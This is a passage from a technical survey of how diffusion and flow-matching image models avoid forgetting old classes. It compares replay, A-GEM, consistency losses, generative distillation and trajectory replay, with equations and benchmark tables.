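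The corrected gradient $\tilde g$ is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so the first-order term in the earlier expansion is zero. $\tilde g$ is also the closest gradient to the original that satisfies the constraint.

In the toy model, projection stops the old output from drifting further but doesn't undo the error from the first step. The old class's loss starts at its minimum, so $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and projection leaves the first step unchanged, which raises the old output from 1 to 1.2. From then on, the gradients conflict. At the second step, in the order $(w, b_{\text{old}}, b_{\text{new}})$, they are $g = (-1.6, 0, -1.6)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0.2, 0.2, 0)$, and the projection gives $\tilde g = (-0.8, 0.8, -1.6)$. This update raises $w$ and lowers the old offset by the same amount, so the old output stays at 1.2 while the new one approaches 3. Replay would bring the old output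 back to 1.

A-GEM needs less computation than GEM, the earlier method it is based on. GEM keeps a separate constraint for each old task and solves a small optimisation problem whenever an update violates any of them. A-GEM uses a single constraint on the average across old tasks, so performance on one old task can get worse if performance on another improves.

For classifiers, plain replay was more accurate than A-GEM and faster to train. With thirteen stored images per class on CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues measured 63.1% accuracy for A-GEM and 68.5% for the best version of replay. With one image per class, training took 230 seconds for A-GEM, 116 for replay and 87 for naive fine-tuning. They found that A-GEM underfits because it never trains directly on the stored images. Underfitting might be an advantage for a diffusion model with few stored images.

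### Continual Consistency Diffusion

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on diffusion models, along with their own, Continual Consistency Diffusion (CCD). CCD adds three terms to a replay loss with equal weights:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + L_{\text{store}} + \kappa_1 L_{\text{IKC}} + \kappa_2 L_{\text{UKC}} + \kappa_3 L_{\text{LKC}}$$

Each term compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of it from before the current task. Below, $\hat x$ is a stored image with label $\hat c$, and $x$ is an image with label $c$ from the current training data.

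Inter-task knowledge consistency (IKC) compares the two models' noise predictions:

$$L_{\text{IKC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,(u-v)^\top \varphi\,(u-v)\right], \qquad u = \epsilon_{\text{old}}(\hat x_t, t, \hat c),\quad v = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

The matrix $\varphi$ comes from the frozen model's gradients and makes some differences count more than others.

Unconditional knowledge consistency (UKC) compares the predictions made without a label, which guided sampling relies on:

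$$L_{\text{UKC}} = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t) - \mu_{\text{old}}(\hat x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the next, slightly cleaner image, which follows from the noise prediction by the sampling formula.

Label knowledge consistency (LKC) uses a small added predictor $h$ that estimates an image's label from the network's internal features:

$$L_{\text{LKC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid\hat x_0)\,\Vert\,h(\cdot\mid x_0)\big)\right]$$

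In these losses, the frozen and current models receive different images, whereas distillation normally compares them on the same input. This is reasonable for noise predictions if both images carry the same noise, since both outputs should then be close to that noise. It is harder to justify for labels, because it pulls the label estimate for a new image towards the estimate for an unrelated old one. The weight in the UKC term is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues say it emphasises the middle of the process, but on the standard schedule it rises from about 0.007 at step 700 to 33 at step 50 and is largest at the low-noise end, where forgetting is mildest.

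All three terms nonetheless helped on MNIST, with each weighted at only $10^{-5}$. Replay alone had an average FID (the MF score) of 67.60. Adding IKC reduced it to 57.92, adding LKC as well gave 50.70, and all three together gave 48.97. The score was sensitive to the weights. Raising $\kappa_1$ to $10^{-3}$ increased it to 293.36, and the other datasets needed weights nearer $10^{-7}$.

### The benchmark on four datasets

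The full benchmark splits MNIST into five tasks and CIFAR-100, Oxford-Flowers and CUB-Birds into ten each, with all images resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues tried keeping 512, 2,560 and 5,120 old images in total. The table gives the average FID after the final task. Its last column gives the mean IMF score, which also reflects earlier stages.

| Store | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Birds | Mean | Mean IMF |
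|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Replay | 97.57 | 94.19 | 88.36 | 130.57 | 102.67 | 96.95 |
| 512 | A-GEM | 94.67 | 96.85 | 89.41 | 121.73 | 100.66 | 97.26 |
| 512 | CCD | 79.76 | 96.34 | 86.11 | 121.15 | 95.84 | 85.34 |
| 2,560 | Replay | 73.60 | 103.38 | 67.89 | 373.50 | 154.59 | 147.29 |
| 2,560 | A-GEM | 69.77 | 104.58 | 66.36 | 103.78 | 86.12 | 87.12 |
| 2,560 | CCD | 67.48 | 101.51 | 65.31 | 106.93 | 85.31 | 78.36 |
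| 5,120 | Replay | 60.40 | 103.34 | 67.19 | 135.98 | 91.73 | 119.92 |
| 5,120 | A-GEM | 68.59 | 103.87 | 65.39 | 70.33 | 77.05 | 96.66 |
| 5,120 | CCD | 48.97 | 102.09 | 64.97 | 67.00 | 70.76 | 69.85 |
| All data | Joint training | 4.99 | 65.97 | 21.16 | 35.80 | 31.98 | 31.98 |

CCD has the best mean at every store size, but its lead over A-GEM is only 0.8 at the middle size. The best method that stored no old images averaged 109.31, so even storing 512 images helped somewhat.

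Plain replay collapsed on birds with 2,560 stored images. Its FID of 373.50 is far worse than with either the smaller or the larger store, so the size of the store is unlikely to be the reason. Training seems to have become unstable. Something similar happened on MNIST with the largest store, where replay finished at 60.40 but had an IMF of 135.19, so its first four stages averaged about 154. The ablation's baseline, which should be nearly the same method, had an IMF of 48.79. Differences that large suggest single results in this table may depend heavily on chance.

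The bird dataset also accounts for most of A-GEM's apparent advantage over replay. On the other three datasets, the two methods' means differ by less than 2.5 points at every size, and replay is ahead at the smallest and largest sizes.

Storing more images did not help on CIFAR-100, where all three methods were 5 to 9 points better with 512 stored images than with 5,120. Liu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the stored images matters more than their number, though they did not test this. They attribute CCD's weak results on this dataset to its classes having little in common, which leaves less shared knowledge to preserve. After the last task, none of the methods could generate the first CIFAR-100 classes, even with the largest number of stored images.

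Every method also did much worse than joint training, whose mean FID of 31.98 is less than half of CCD's best. Missing data cannot explain the whole gap. Oxford-Flowers has only 8,189 images, so the largest store could hold more than half of them, yet the best FID on that dataset was three times that of joint training.

The training settings are a more likely cause. Zając and colleagues scored 6.37 on five MNIST tasks with 200 images per task, and 15.56 even when they gave replay full weight. Liu and colleagues' replay scored 60.40 with a much larger store. The figures are not strictly comparable because the networks, labels and evaluations differ. But joint training scored 4.99 in Liu and colleagues' study, so their network could learn the task well. They gave the stored images full weight and used one learning rate for every dataset. Tuning these settings might have helped replay more than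 a larger store did.

### Which images are worth keeping?

The first requirement for a very small store is that it contain every class. Reservoir sampling, a common method, gives each image seen so far an equal chance of being in the store. Chaudhry and colleagues found that with about one image per class, it sometimes left out earlier classes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.1%, against 56.6% for methods that reserved a place for each class. With thirteen images per class, reservoir sampling performed best. Their compromise starts with reservoir sampling and switches to fixed places when any class is down to its last image.

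Choosing among the images of a class is harder. Takeda, Oizumi and Karakida (2026), in *Continual Learning in Modern Hopfield Networks with an Application to Diffusion Models*, approach this through a mathematical model of memory. A modern Hopfield network stores a set of patterns $X = \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}$ and gives any point $\xi$ an energy:

$$E(\xi\mid X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,x_i^\top \xi) + \tfrac12\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

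The energy is low where many stored patterns lie close together and high around an isolated one, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it varies. Suppose a diffusion model perfectly fits a finite set of images blurred by noise of standard deviation $\tau$. If the images, treated as vectors, all have the same length, then the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each point has the same form as this energy, with $\beta = 1/\tau^2$.

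Takeda and colleagues define the forgetting of an image $x$ as the rise in its energy when the new data replace the old:

$$\Delta E(x) = E(x\mid X_{\text{new}}) - E(x\mid X_{\text{old}})$$

A rise in the energy of $x$ means that the new model is less likely to produce $x$. In one analysis, the patterns are a cluster of $N$ similar ones plus one outlier at right angles to them all, and the new task is a small random rotation of the whole set. For large $\beta$, the outlier's energy provably rises more than a clustered pattern's. Neighbours widen the low-energy valley around a clustered pattern, so a small shift leaves the pattern inside, while an outlier sits in a narrow valley of its own.

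The proof shows that the outlier's rise is larger than a clustered pattern's, but not that the difference is large. In Takeda and colleagues' example, which has 12 clustered patterns in 50 dimensions, a similarity of 0.35 and $\beta = 8$, their leading-order formula gives a rise only about 9% larger for the outlier.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes, using both Stable Diffusion and a smaller diffusion model trained from scratch. After the second task, they added heavy noise to each old image, let the model remove it and measured the error. Images with higher energy had larger errors in both models. But this measurement does not subtract the error from before the second task, and unusual images may be harder to reconstruct even for a model that has forgotten nothing.

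The replay experiment gets around part of this problem by comparing errors with and without a store. Takeda and colleagues kept either the 5,000 highest-energy images of the first task's 25,000 or the 5,000 lowest. The theory predicts that replaying image $r$ helps image $k$ by roughly

$$\frac{p}{1+p}\,\Delta E(x_k)$$

where $p$ measures how strongly $r$ contributes to the energy at $k$. For a replayed image itself, $p$ is close to 1, so it recovers about half of its own loss. For another member of its cluster the benefit is much smaller, and between the cluster and the outlier it almost vanishes. The results followed this pattern. High-energy images brought a large improvement over a narrow range of unusual images, and low-energy ones brought a smaller improvement over a wider range. In the smaller model, the high-energy store gave the largest total improvement, followed by a random one.

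That does not yet justify filling a store with outliers. The evaluation covered all the old images, including the 5,000 the model had just rehearsed, so memorising those would improve the score. Outliers also misrepresent their classes, and a model that rehearses only unusual dogs may come to generate mostly unusual dogs. Separate FIDs for the old classes would reveal this, but reconstruction error would not. The theory also assumes a model that fits each task perfectly, so it leaves out the damage from sharing a trunk. Random selection within each class remains a sensible default. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), it also did better than choosing stored examples by their similarity to the current batch.

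### Storage, privacy and licences

Disk space rarely limits how much old data can be kept. At 32 by 32 pixels in colour, 5,120 images take about 16 megabytes, whereas the weights of DiT-XL/2 take about 2.7 gigabytes at standard precision. Larger images need more space, but a model that works on compressed images can store them in that form. Stable Diffusion, for example, compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 numbers. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks restrict the stored data partly to keep the problem distinct from joint training. An owner who may legally keep all the old data could rehearse a different random sample of it at each step, which would avoid most of the computation of retraining and greatly reduce overfitting.

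Privacy is a more serious limit. A store holds real records for as long as the model keeps learning, and heavy rehearsal can make the model reproduce them. The copying in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* came from training sets of one or two thousand images, larger than many of the stores described above. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a scan, removing it from the store does not remove what the model has already memorised. Compressing the stored data doesn't protect privacy either, because the decoder turns it back into a recognisable picture.

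Licences, like privacy rules, can prevent a company from keeping old data. A contract may let the company train on a photo collection but require it to delete its copies when the contract ends. The only old examples available are then those the model can still generate.

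## Can the model rehearse on its own samples?

When the old images are no longer available, the model can generate similar ones to train on. Generative replay freezes a copy of the model before each addition and uses that copy to generate samples of the old classes. The supply is unlimited, so the model need not overfit to a few hundred stored images. But every flaw in the samples becomes part of the training data and carries over to the next frozen copy.

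### From random inputs to generated images

In 1995, before there were good image generators, Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, in which a program feeds made-up inputs to the old network, records its outputs and mixes these input-output pairs into the new training data. For very simple tasks, such as pairing binary patterns, random noise works well enough as the input.

Rehearsing on random noise does not work for images. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on a series of tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of MNIST digits in a different way. Replaying random noise with the old network's recorded outputs did nothing to stop the forgetting, but replaying images from a GAN kept accuracy on the earlier tasks almost intact.

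Their method trains a classifier $S$ alongside the GAN. For each new task, a frozen GAN $G_{\text{old}}$ generates images like those of the earlier tasks and the frozen old classifier labels them. The new classifier then minimises

$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{new}}\big[\ell(S(x),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{\text{old}}}\big[\ell(S(x'),\,S_{\text{old}}(x'))\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a classification loss and $r$ is the weight on the new task. The GAN trains on the same mixture of real and generated images, so that it can supply both at the next task.

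On easy data, repeated training on generated samples reduces accuracy only slightly. Shin and colleagues trained five classifiers on digits in sequence, each from scratch. Every classifier after the first learned only from the output of the previous classifier and GAN. Accuracy on real digits fell from 98.81% for the first to 98.56% for the fifth.

Learning without forgetting, a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, needs no generator. It feeds the new task's images to the frozen old network and trains the current network to match its outputs. This is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to match a frozen teacher. The method is weaker when the new images look nothing like the old ones. Shin and colleagues used it to train a classifier on MNIST digits after photographs of house numbers, and accuracy on house numbers dropped once the shared layers began to train. When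 they computed the same loss on generated house numbers instead, the classifier kept most of what it had learned.

### Memory Replay GANs

That work used the generator to keep a classifier from forgetting. Wu and colleagues aimed to prevent forgetting in the generator itself, and they gave it a class label as input. Without the label, a separate classifier has to guess the class of each replayed image, and the samples are biased towards recent classes.

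They tried two ways of using the frozen copy. Joint retraining adds generated images of every old class to the real images of the new one and trains the GAN on the whole set as if all of it were real. Replay alignment leaves the discriminator with new images only. It ties the generator to its frozen copy directly, by giving both the same noise $z$ and the same old label $c$ and penalising any difference between the two images:

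$$L_{\text{RA}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c}\left[\,\lVert G_\theta(z,c) - G_{\text{old}}(z,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

A pixel-by-pixel comparison makes sense because the generator starts from the frozen copy's weights, so at first the two produce identical images. The comparison also avoids the weakness of Learning without Forgetting, because its inputs are noise and old labels, none of which come from the new class.

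The table shows the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class, for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. The last column gives FID on LSUN, where Wu and colleagues added bedrooms, kitchens, churches and towers in turn at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Method | MNIST, ten digits | SVHN, first five | SVHN, all ten | LSUN FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 10.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 110.1 |
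| Replay without labels | 85.4% | 61.3% | 47.3% | 93.7 |
| Joint retraining | 97.0% | 80.9% | 66.5% | 49.7 |
| Replay alignment | 97.0% | 76.1% | 66.8% | 37.7 |
| Joint training on real data | 96.9% | 85.3% | 84.8% | – |

Both variants match joint training on MNIST but fall behind it on SVHN as the sequence grows. They are 4 to 9 points below it after five digits and 18 points below after ten. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the limited capacity of the network, which they had kept small for this dataset, but joint training fitted all ten digits in the same network with hardly any loss. Errors passed from copy to copy probably account for some of the gap.

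A harder sequence made such errors visible. *GAN Memory with No Forgetting* (2020) trained a Memory Replay GAN on six very different collections in turn: flowers, cathedrals, cats, brain scans, chest X-rays and anime faces. As training went on, the GAN's images of the earlier collections grew blurrier and their artifacts became stronger.

### Why plain replay blurs a diffusion model

A GAN generates an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model may need a thousand, so generating replay images at every training step is practical only with a fast sampler. Masip and colleagues used DDIM with the fewest steps that gave recognisable objects, which was 2 for Fashion-MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Plain replay then treats the generated images as real ones, adding fresh noise to them and training the model to predict that noise. On the $i$-th task, the new data get a weight of $1/i$ and the replayed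 images get the rest.

The trouble is that a few-step sample is not a fair sample of what the frozen model knows. A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. Let each image be a single number, and let an old class follow a bell curve centred at zero with standard deviation $s$. Write the noisy input as $\cos\phi\,x_0 + \sin\phi\,\epsilon$, so that $\phi = 90°$ is pure noise and $\phi = 0°$ is the finished image. Even if the model predicts noise perfectly, two DDIM steps of 45° each produce samples with standard deviation

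$$s' = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

A student that fits these samples perfectly learns a class with spread $s'$ instead of $s$. At the next addition, the student becomes the teacher, and the spread changes again in the same way. The table starts from $s = 1$ and gives the learned spread after each addition.

| Teacher steps | At first | 1 addition | 2 additions | 3 additions | 4 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
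| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Replay loses fine detail first. After one round of two-step replay, a feature with a spread of 1 keeps half of that spread, but a feature with a spread of 0.1 keeps only a tenth of it. In an image, the features with small spread are mostly textures and edges, so the image becomes blurry.

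Masip and colleagues saw this in their samples of old classes, which became smoother with every task. A T-shirt kept its silhouette but lost its detail, and a CIFAR-10 cat ended up extremely blurry. Naive fine-tuning has nearly the opposite effect, mainly harming the high-noise steps.

### Generative distillation

The frozen model's knowledge lies in its noise predictions at every noise level, and a finished image passes on only a little of it. Generative distillation, the method that Masip and colleagues propose, copies the predictions themselves. One training step on task $i$ goes as follows:

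1. Take a real image of a new class, add noise $\epsilon$ at a random step $t$ to get $x_t$, and compute the usual noise-prediction loss.
2. Let the frozen teacher generate an image with a few DDIM steps.
3. Add noise to that image at another random step $u$ to get $\bar x_u$.
4. Ask both teacher and student to predict the noise in $\bar x_u$, and penalise the difference.

The full loss is

$$L = \frac1i\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \left(1-\frac1i\right)\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{old}}(\bar x_u,u) - \epsilon_\theta(\bar x_u,u)\rVert^2$$

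with $\lambda = 0.75$. It differs from plain replay in one place, the target. Plain replay asks for the noise that the program added, and the right answer to that question depends on the flawed images. Here the target is the teacher's own prediction, which is just as good at $\bar x_u$ whether or not the image underneath is blurred. In the one-dimensional example, a student that matches the teacher's predictions keeps a spread of 1 however few steps the teacher takes. Replay alignment rests on the same principle, since it too compares student and teacher on identical inputs.

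Masip and colleagues tested this on five tasks of two classes each, without giving the model labels. The table shows the pooled FID and the KLD, their measure of the class mix, after the last task.

| Method | Teacher steps | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST KLD | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 KLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | – | 15.5 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.12 |
| Naive fine-tuning | – | 68.8 | 4.82 | 55.8 | 1.14 |
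| Plain replay | 2 | 211.8 | 3.39 | 166.7 | 1.45 |
| Plain replay | 10 | 121.4 | 0.98 | 96.4 | 0.74 |
| Plain replay | 100 | 57.5 | 0.61 | 66.5 | 0.43 |
| Generative distillation | 2 | 23.5 | 0.25 | 48.8 | 0.69 |
| Generative distillation | 10 | 20.3 | 0.13 | 42.3 | 0.15 |
| Generative distillation | 100 | 23.7 | 0.12 | 30.5 | 0.27 |
| Distillation on new images | – | 65.0 | 0.37 | 62.1 | 0.49 |
| Distillation on pure noise | – | 38.9 | 0.85 | 51.4 | 0.75 |

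At the step counts chosen for the main experiments, distillation cut FID from 211.8 to 23.5 on Fashion-MNIST and from 96.4 to 42.3 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, distillation with two teacher steps did far better than plain replay with 100. On CIFAR-10, better samples still helped, and with 100 teacher steps distillation matched joint training's FID.

Masip and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by running the whole Fashion-MNIST sequence many times and keeping the best value, which nobody adding classes in practice could do. But the same value worked on CIFAR-10 without further tuning.

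### Worse than no protection?

Plain replay at its main settings has a worse FID than naive fine-tuning on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it is still worse on CIFAR-10 with 100 teacher steps. Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found replay worse, with an FID of 184.9 against 67.7 for naive fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, and 84.3 against 53.6 on CIFAR-10.

With ten teacher steps or more, plain replay preserved more of the class mix than fine-tuning did, as its lower KLD on both datasets shows. Its FID is worse because of how FID, pooled here over all ten classes, responds to each model's errors. A fine-tuned model produces clear images of the two newest classes and hardly any of the other eight, which raises pooled FID only moderately. A model trained with plain replay still produces some images of the old classes, but they are poor, and poor images raise FID more than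 missing ones do.

The blurred images also kept some information about their classes. A classifier that rehearsed on them reached 50% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 17% for one that did not rehearse. With two teacher steps, though, the KLD is better than fine-tuning's on Fashion-MNIST only by an amount within the margin of error, and it is slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Neither model produces usable images of the old classes.

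### Distilling on new images or pure noise

The methods in the last two rows of the table don't need the teacher to generate images, so both should run much faster. Distillation on new images applies Learning without Forgetting to diffusion. The teacher and student both predict the noise in noisy pictures of the new classes. Distillation on pure noise gives both models random noise at every step number.

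Using new images gave a fairly good mix of classes but poor pictures, and artifacts accumulated from task to task. The FID was close to that of naive fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. Using pure noise gave better pictures but a worse mix of classes. Its FID of 38.9 on Fashion-MNIST was better than any that plain replay achieved.

A model may be able to learn so much from inputs with no image in them because real inputs are also almost pure noise at the high-noise steps, where the model determines the image's main content. At the low-noise steps, pure noise is unlike any input the model will receive, so new images might work better there. An easy experiment would be to use noise at the high-noise steps and new images at the low-noise steps.

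### What it costs

Masip and colleagues timed each method on one older graphics card, with 2 teacher steps for Fashion-MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, ms per training step | CIFAR-10, ms per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 253 | 383 |
| Plain replay | 664 | 1,882 |
| Generative distillation | 748 | 1,993 |

Nearly all the extra time goes into generating images. Distillation adds one more pass through the teacher, which takes 6% to 13% more time than plain replay. Both methods keep two copies of the network in memory. This is a minor problem for a model with a hundred million weights, but with a large text-to-image model, training may no longer fit on the available hardware.

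### Why plain replay worked for others

Zając and colleagues also used plain replay on five pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes and got an average FID of 31.61, far below the 211.8 above. Masip and colleagues point to several differences. Zając and colleagues generated their replay images with the original sampler, which takes all thousand steps. Because this is slow, they made one fixed set per task instead of generating fresh images throughout. They also told the model which task each image belonged to.

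The number of steps probably matters most. Going from 2 to 100 steps cut the FID of plain replay from 211.8 to 57.5 with nothing else changed. Giving the model the task number should also help, because it can then keep flawed old images separate from clean new ones. Some of the remaining gap comes from the measure, because Zając and colleagues averaged a separate FID for each task.

Careful sampling does not always prevent forgetting with plain replay. Masip and colleagues cite two other groups who saw severe forgetting even with the original sampler. Plain replay can also work without labels. Palma and colleagues used it to train a flow-matching model without labels, which reached 35.0 on Fashion-MNIST with only ten sampling steps once they had tuned the replay weight. Flow-matching paths are straighter, so using only ten steps degrades the samples less. Plain replay can be good enough for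 a single addition if the samples are well made. DreamBooth, a popular way of adding one subject to a text-to-image model, relies on a version of it.

### Trajectory replay

Generative distillation still has to finish an image before adding noise to it again. Trajectory replay, which Palma and colleagues proposed in October 2026, skips both steps. It runs the frozen model only part of the way from noise to image and compares teacher and student at that point.

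The method applies to flow-matching models. Let $\tau$ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity (direction and speed of movement) that the frozen model predicts. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a random $\tau$.
2. Start from noise and follow $v_{\text{old}}$ as far as $\tau$, which gives a half-made old image $\tilde x_\tau$.
3. Take a real new image $x_1$ and noise $z$, and mix them into $x_\tau = \tau x_1 + (1-\tau)z$.
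4. Update the student to reduce

$$\lambda\,\lVert v_\theta(\tilde x_\tau,\tau) - v_{\text{old}}(\tilde x_\tau,\tau)\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau) - (x_1 - z)\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the student to match the teacher's velocity at points on the teacher's sampling trajectories. The second is ordinary flow matching on the new data.

Palma and colleagues prove what a perfect student would learn. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the densities of old and new points at a given $\tau$. At any point $x$ the loss is then a weighted sum of two squared errors, and its minimum is the weighted average

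$$v^\star = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{old}}\,v_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}\,v_{\text{new}}}{\lambda\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}}$$

The student's velocity matches the teacher's in regions where only old images pass, and follows the new data in regions where only new images pass. The numerator adds two flows of probability, each a density times a velocity, so the combined flow carries the combined density. The finished samples are therefore a mixture with a share $\lambda$ of old images and $1-\lambda$ of new ones.

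So $\lambda$ sets the old tasks' share of the output, and a constant value is usually a bad choice. With $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout, the newest of five tasks would make up half of the output and the oldest about 6%. Setting $\lambda = k/(k+1)$ when the model already knows $k$ tasks gives each task an equal share. Masip and colleagues used the same weights.

Stopping early saves time. The teacher covers half the path on average and needs one more evaluation for the target, so a 20-step sampler uses about 11.5 evaluations instead of 20. The saving over a whole training sequence was smaller because training the student also takes time. Trajectory replay took 18% less time than plain replay on Fashion-MNIST, about a third less on CIFAR-10 and 39% less on ImageNet-100. Stopping early also limits the sampler's error, which grows along the path. Any remaining error changes only the point where teacher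 and student are compared.

### Results on three datasets

Palma and colleagues split each of the two small datasets into five tasks of two classes and used no labels. They split ImageNet-100 into three tasks of 33 or 34 classes and used labels. In the table, "equal" means $\lambda = k/(k+1)$, and "tuned" means they tried several values of $\lambda$ at each addition and kept the one with the best FID on validation images.

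| Method | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST KLD | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 KLD | ImageNet-100 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 12.5 | 0.04 | 25.9 | 0.10 | 50.7 |
| Naive fine-tuning, flow matching | 64.6 | 5.43 | 51.2 | 1.19 | 103.4 |
| Plain replay, flow matching, equal | 63.9 | 0.53 | 92.4 | 0.74 | 91.3 |
| Plain replay, flow matching, tuned | 35.0 | 0.49 | 43.3 | 0.50 | 88.4 |
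| Generative distillation, diffusion | 25.5 | 0.29 | 38.5 | 0.23 | 85.5 |
| Trajectory replay, equal | 22.1 | 0.07 | 38.6 | 0.24 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory replay, tuned | 21.1 | 0.19 | 31.4 | 0.27 | 70.0 |

Trajectory replay has the best FID on all three datasets among the methods that train without old images. But producing the tuned rows requires real validation images of the old classes and a separate training run for each value of $\lambda$, so only the equal rows are relevant to an owner who has no old data. In those rows, trajectory replay is level with generative distillation on CIFAR-10, slightly ahead on Fashion-MNIST, and clearly ahead on ImageNet-100, though still about 20 points behind joint training there.

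The table also doesn't show what causes the improvement. Unlike plain replay, trajectory replay takes its targets from the teacher and stops early. The only distillation baseline is a diffusion model, so its training method differs too. A flow-matching version of generative distillation would show how much stopping early adds by itself.

Another experiment supports the argument about where errors end up. Palma and colleagues trained a second network to predict the average velocity over a stretch of the path, which lets the teacher jump to any point in one evaluation, though less accurately. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, this raised the FID of plain replay from 92.4 to 180.2, while that of trajectory replay went from 38.6 to 36.8. The less accurate sampling ruined finished images but did no harm when the samples were used only as points for comparing the two models. The jumps saved much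 time only on ImageNet-100, where following the teacher step by step is slow.

A method that works on small photographs may not work on other kinds of images. On the microscope images of cells, generative distillation did worse than naive fine-tuning, while trajectory replay again did best.

### What happens over many additions?

None of these task sequences had more than five tasks, so the model relearned its oldest classes from its own samples at most four times. Over longer sequences, the main worry is that the samples will slowly lose variety.

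*GUIDE* measured such a loss after a single addition. It trained a class-conditional diffusion model on half of CIFAR-10, then on the other half with plain replay, and scored the model's images of the first half for precision and recall.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 9 | 65% | 55% |
| After the second, with all real data | 13 | 64% | 52% |
| After the second, with plain replay | 26 | 67% | 37% |

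Precision held steady while recall fell by a third, so the images still looked right but covered less of each class. Too few sampling steps did not cause this, because the model used a thousand steps for each replayed image. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, the model still generated ordinary apples on plain backgrounds but no longer generated unusual ones with complex surroundings.

A fixed replay set can miss rare images by chance. If one generated image in 10,000 shows a green apple on a patterned cloth, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that has forgotten this type of image cannot generate it for the next set. Generating fresh samples at every training step largely avoids this problem. Masip and colleagues replayed about 1.2 million images per task on Fashion-MNIST, enough to include a one-in-10,000 type about 120 times. But fresh samples cannot restore types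 of image that the teacher has already stopped producing.

The same decline appears in research on model collapse, the decay of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is real data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. Common patterns grow more common and rare ones disappear. In simple Gaussian models that train only on their own output, the variance shrinks towards zero, much as it does in the table of spreads above. Training can stay stable if the first model is good and every round includes enough real data.

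Xie and Hu distinguish catastrophic forgetting, which comes from interference between tasks, from collapse, which comes from a model training on its own output. Generative replay reduces forgetting but introduces some collapse. Each round adds real data only for the new classes, so the data for an old class is always 100% synthetic. In theory, training on such data must eventually lead to collapse. The loosest limit Xie and Hu suggest on the synthetic share, for low-risk creative work, is 90%. Real images of new classes may help preserve general skills such as drawing clean edges, but they contain no information about what the old classes look like.

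A model that rehearses on its own samples may take many rounds to degrade seriously. A model that gains three classes, one at a time, goes through only three rounds, and the loss per round depends on how the program replays the old classes. Classifier-free guidance is best avoided during replay. Xie and Hu warn that conservative sampling of text removes rare cases from the next training set, and guidance does something similar to images. A model trained on guided samples would learn an exaggerated version of each class as the normal one, and guidance in the next round would exaggerate it further. Palma and colleagues switched guidance off when replaying ImageNet-100 classes and used it only for the final images.

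Distillation and trajectory replay should slow the decline, because they copy the teacher's predictions rather than refit a distribution to its samples. Palma and colleagues tested this on five clusters of points. With plain replay, the model drifted further from the right distribution after each addition, while with trajectory replay its distance from that distribution stayed roughly constant. On images, the model ended up favouring recent classes even with trajectory replay. A student never copies its teacher exactly, and Palma and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may compound over long sequences of additions.

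The most direct protection is to store a few real images per class. This would bring the synthetic share below 100%, and the model would be less likely to memorise the stored images because generated ones would supply most of the variety. If real images can't be stored, distillation can be combined with a penalty on changing important weights, as Wang and colleagues did over twenty ImageNet tasks.

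## Can the weights that matter to old classes be protected?

Regularisation methods counter forgetting by penalising changes to the weights. Unlike rehearsal, they need no old images, stored or generated, once training on the old classes is over. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

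### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

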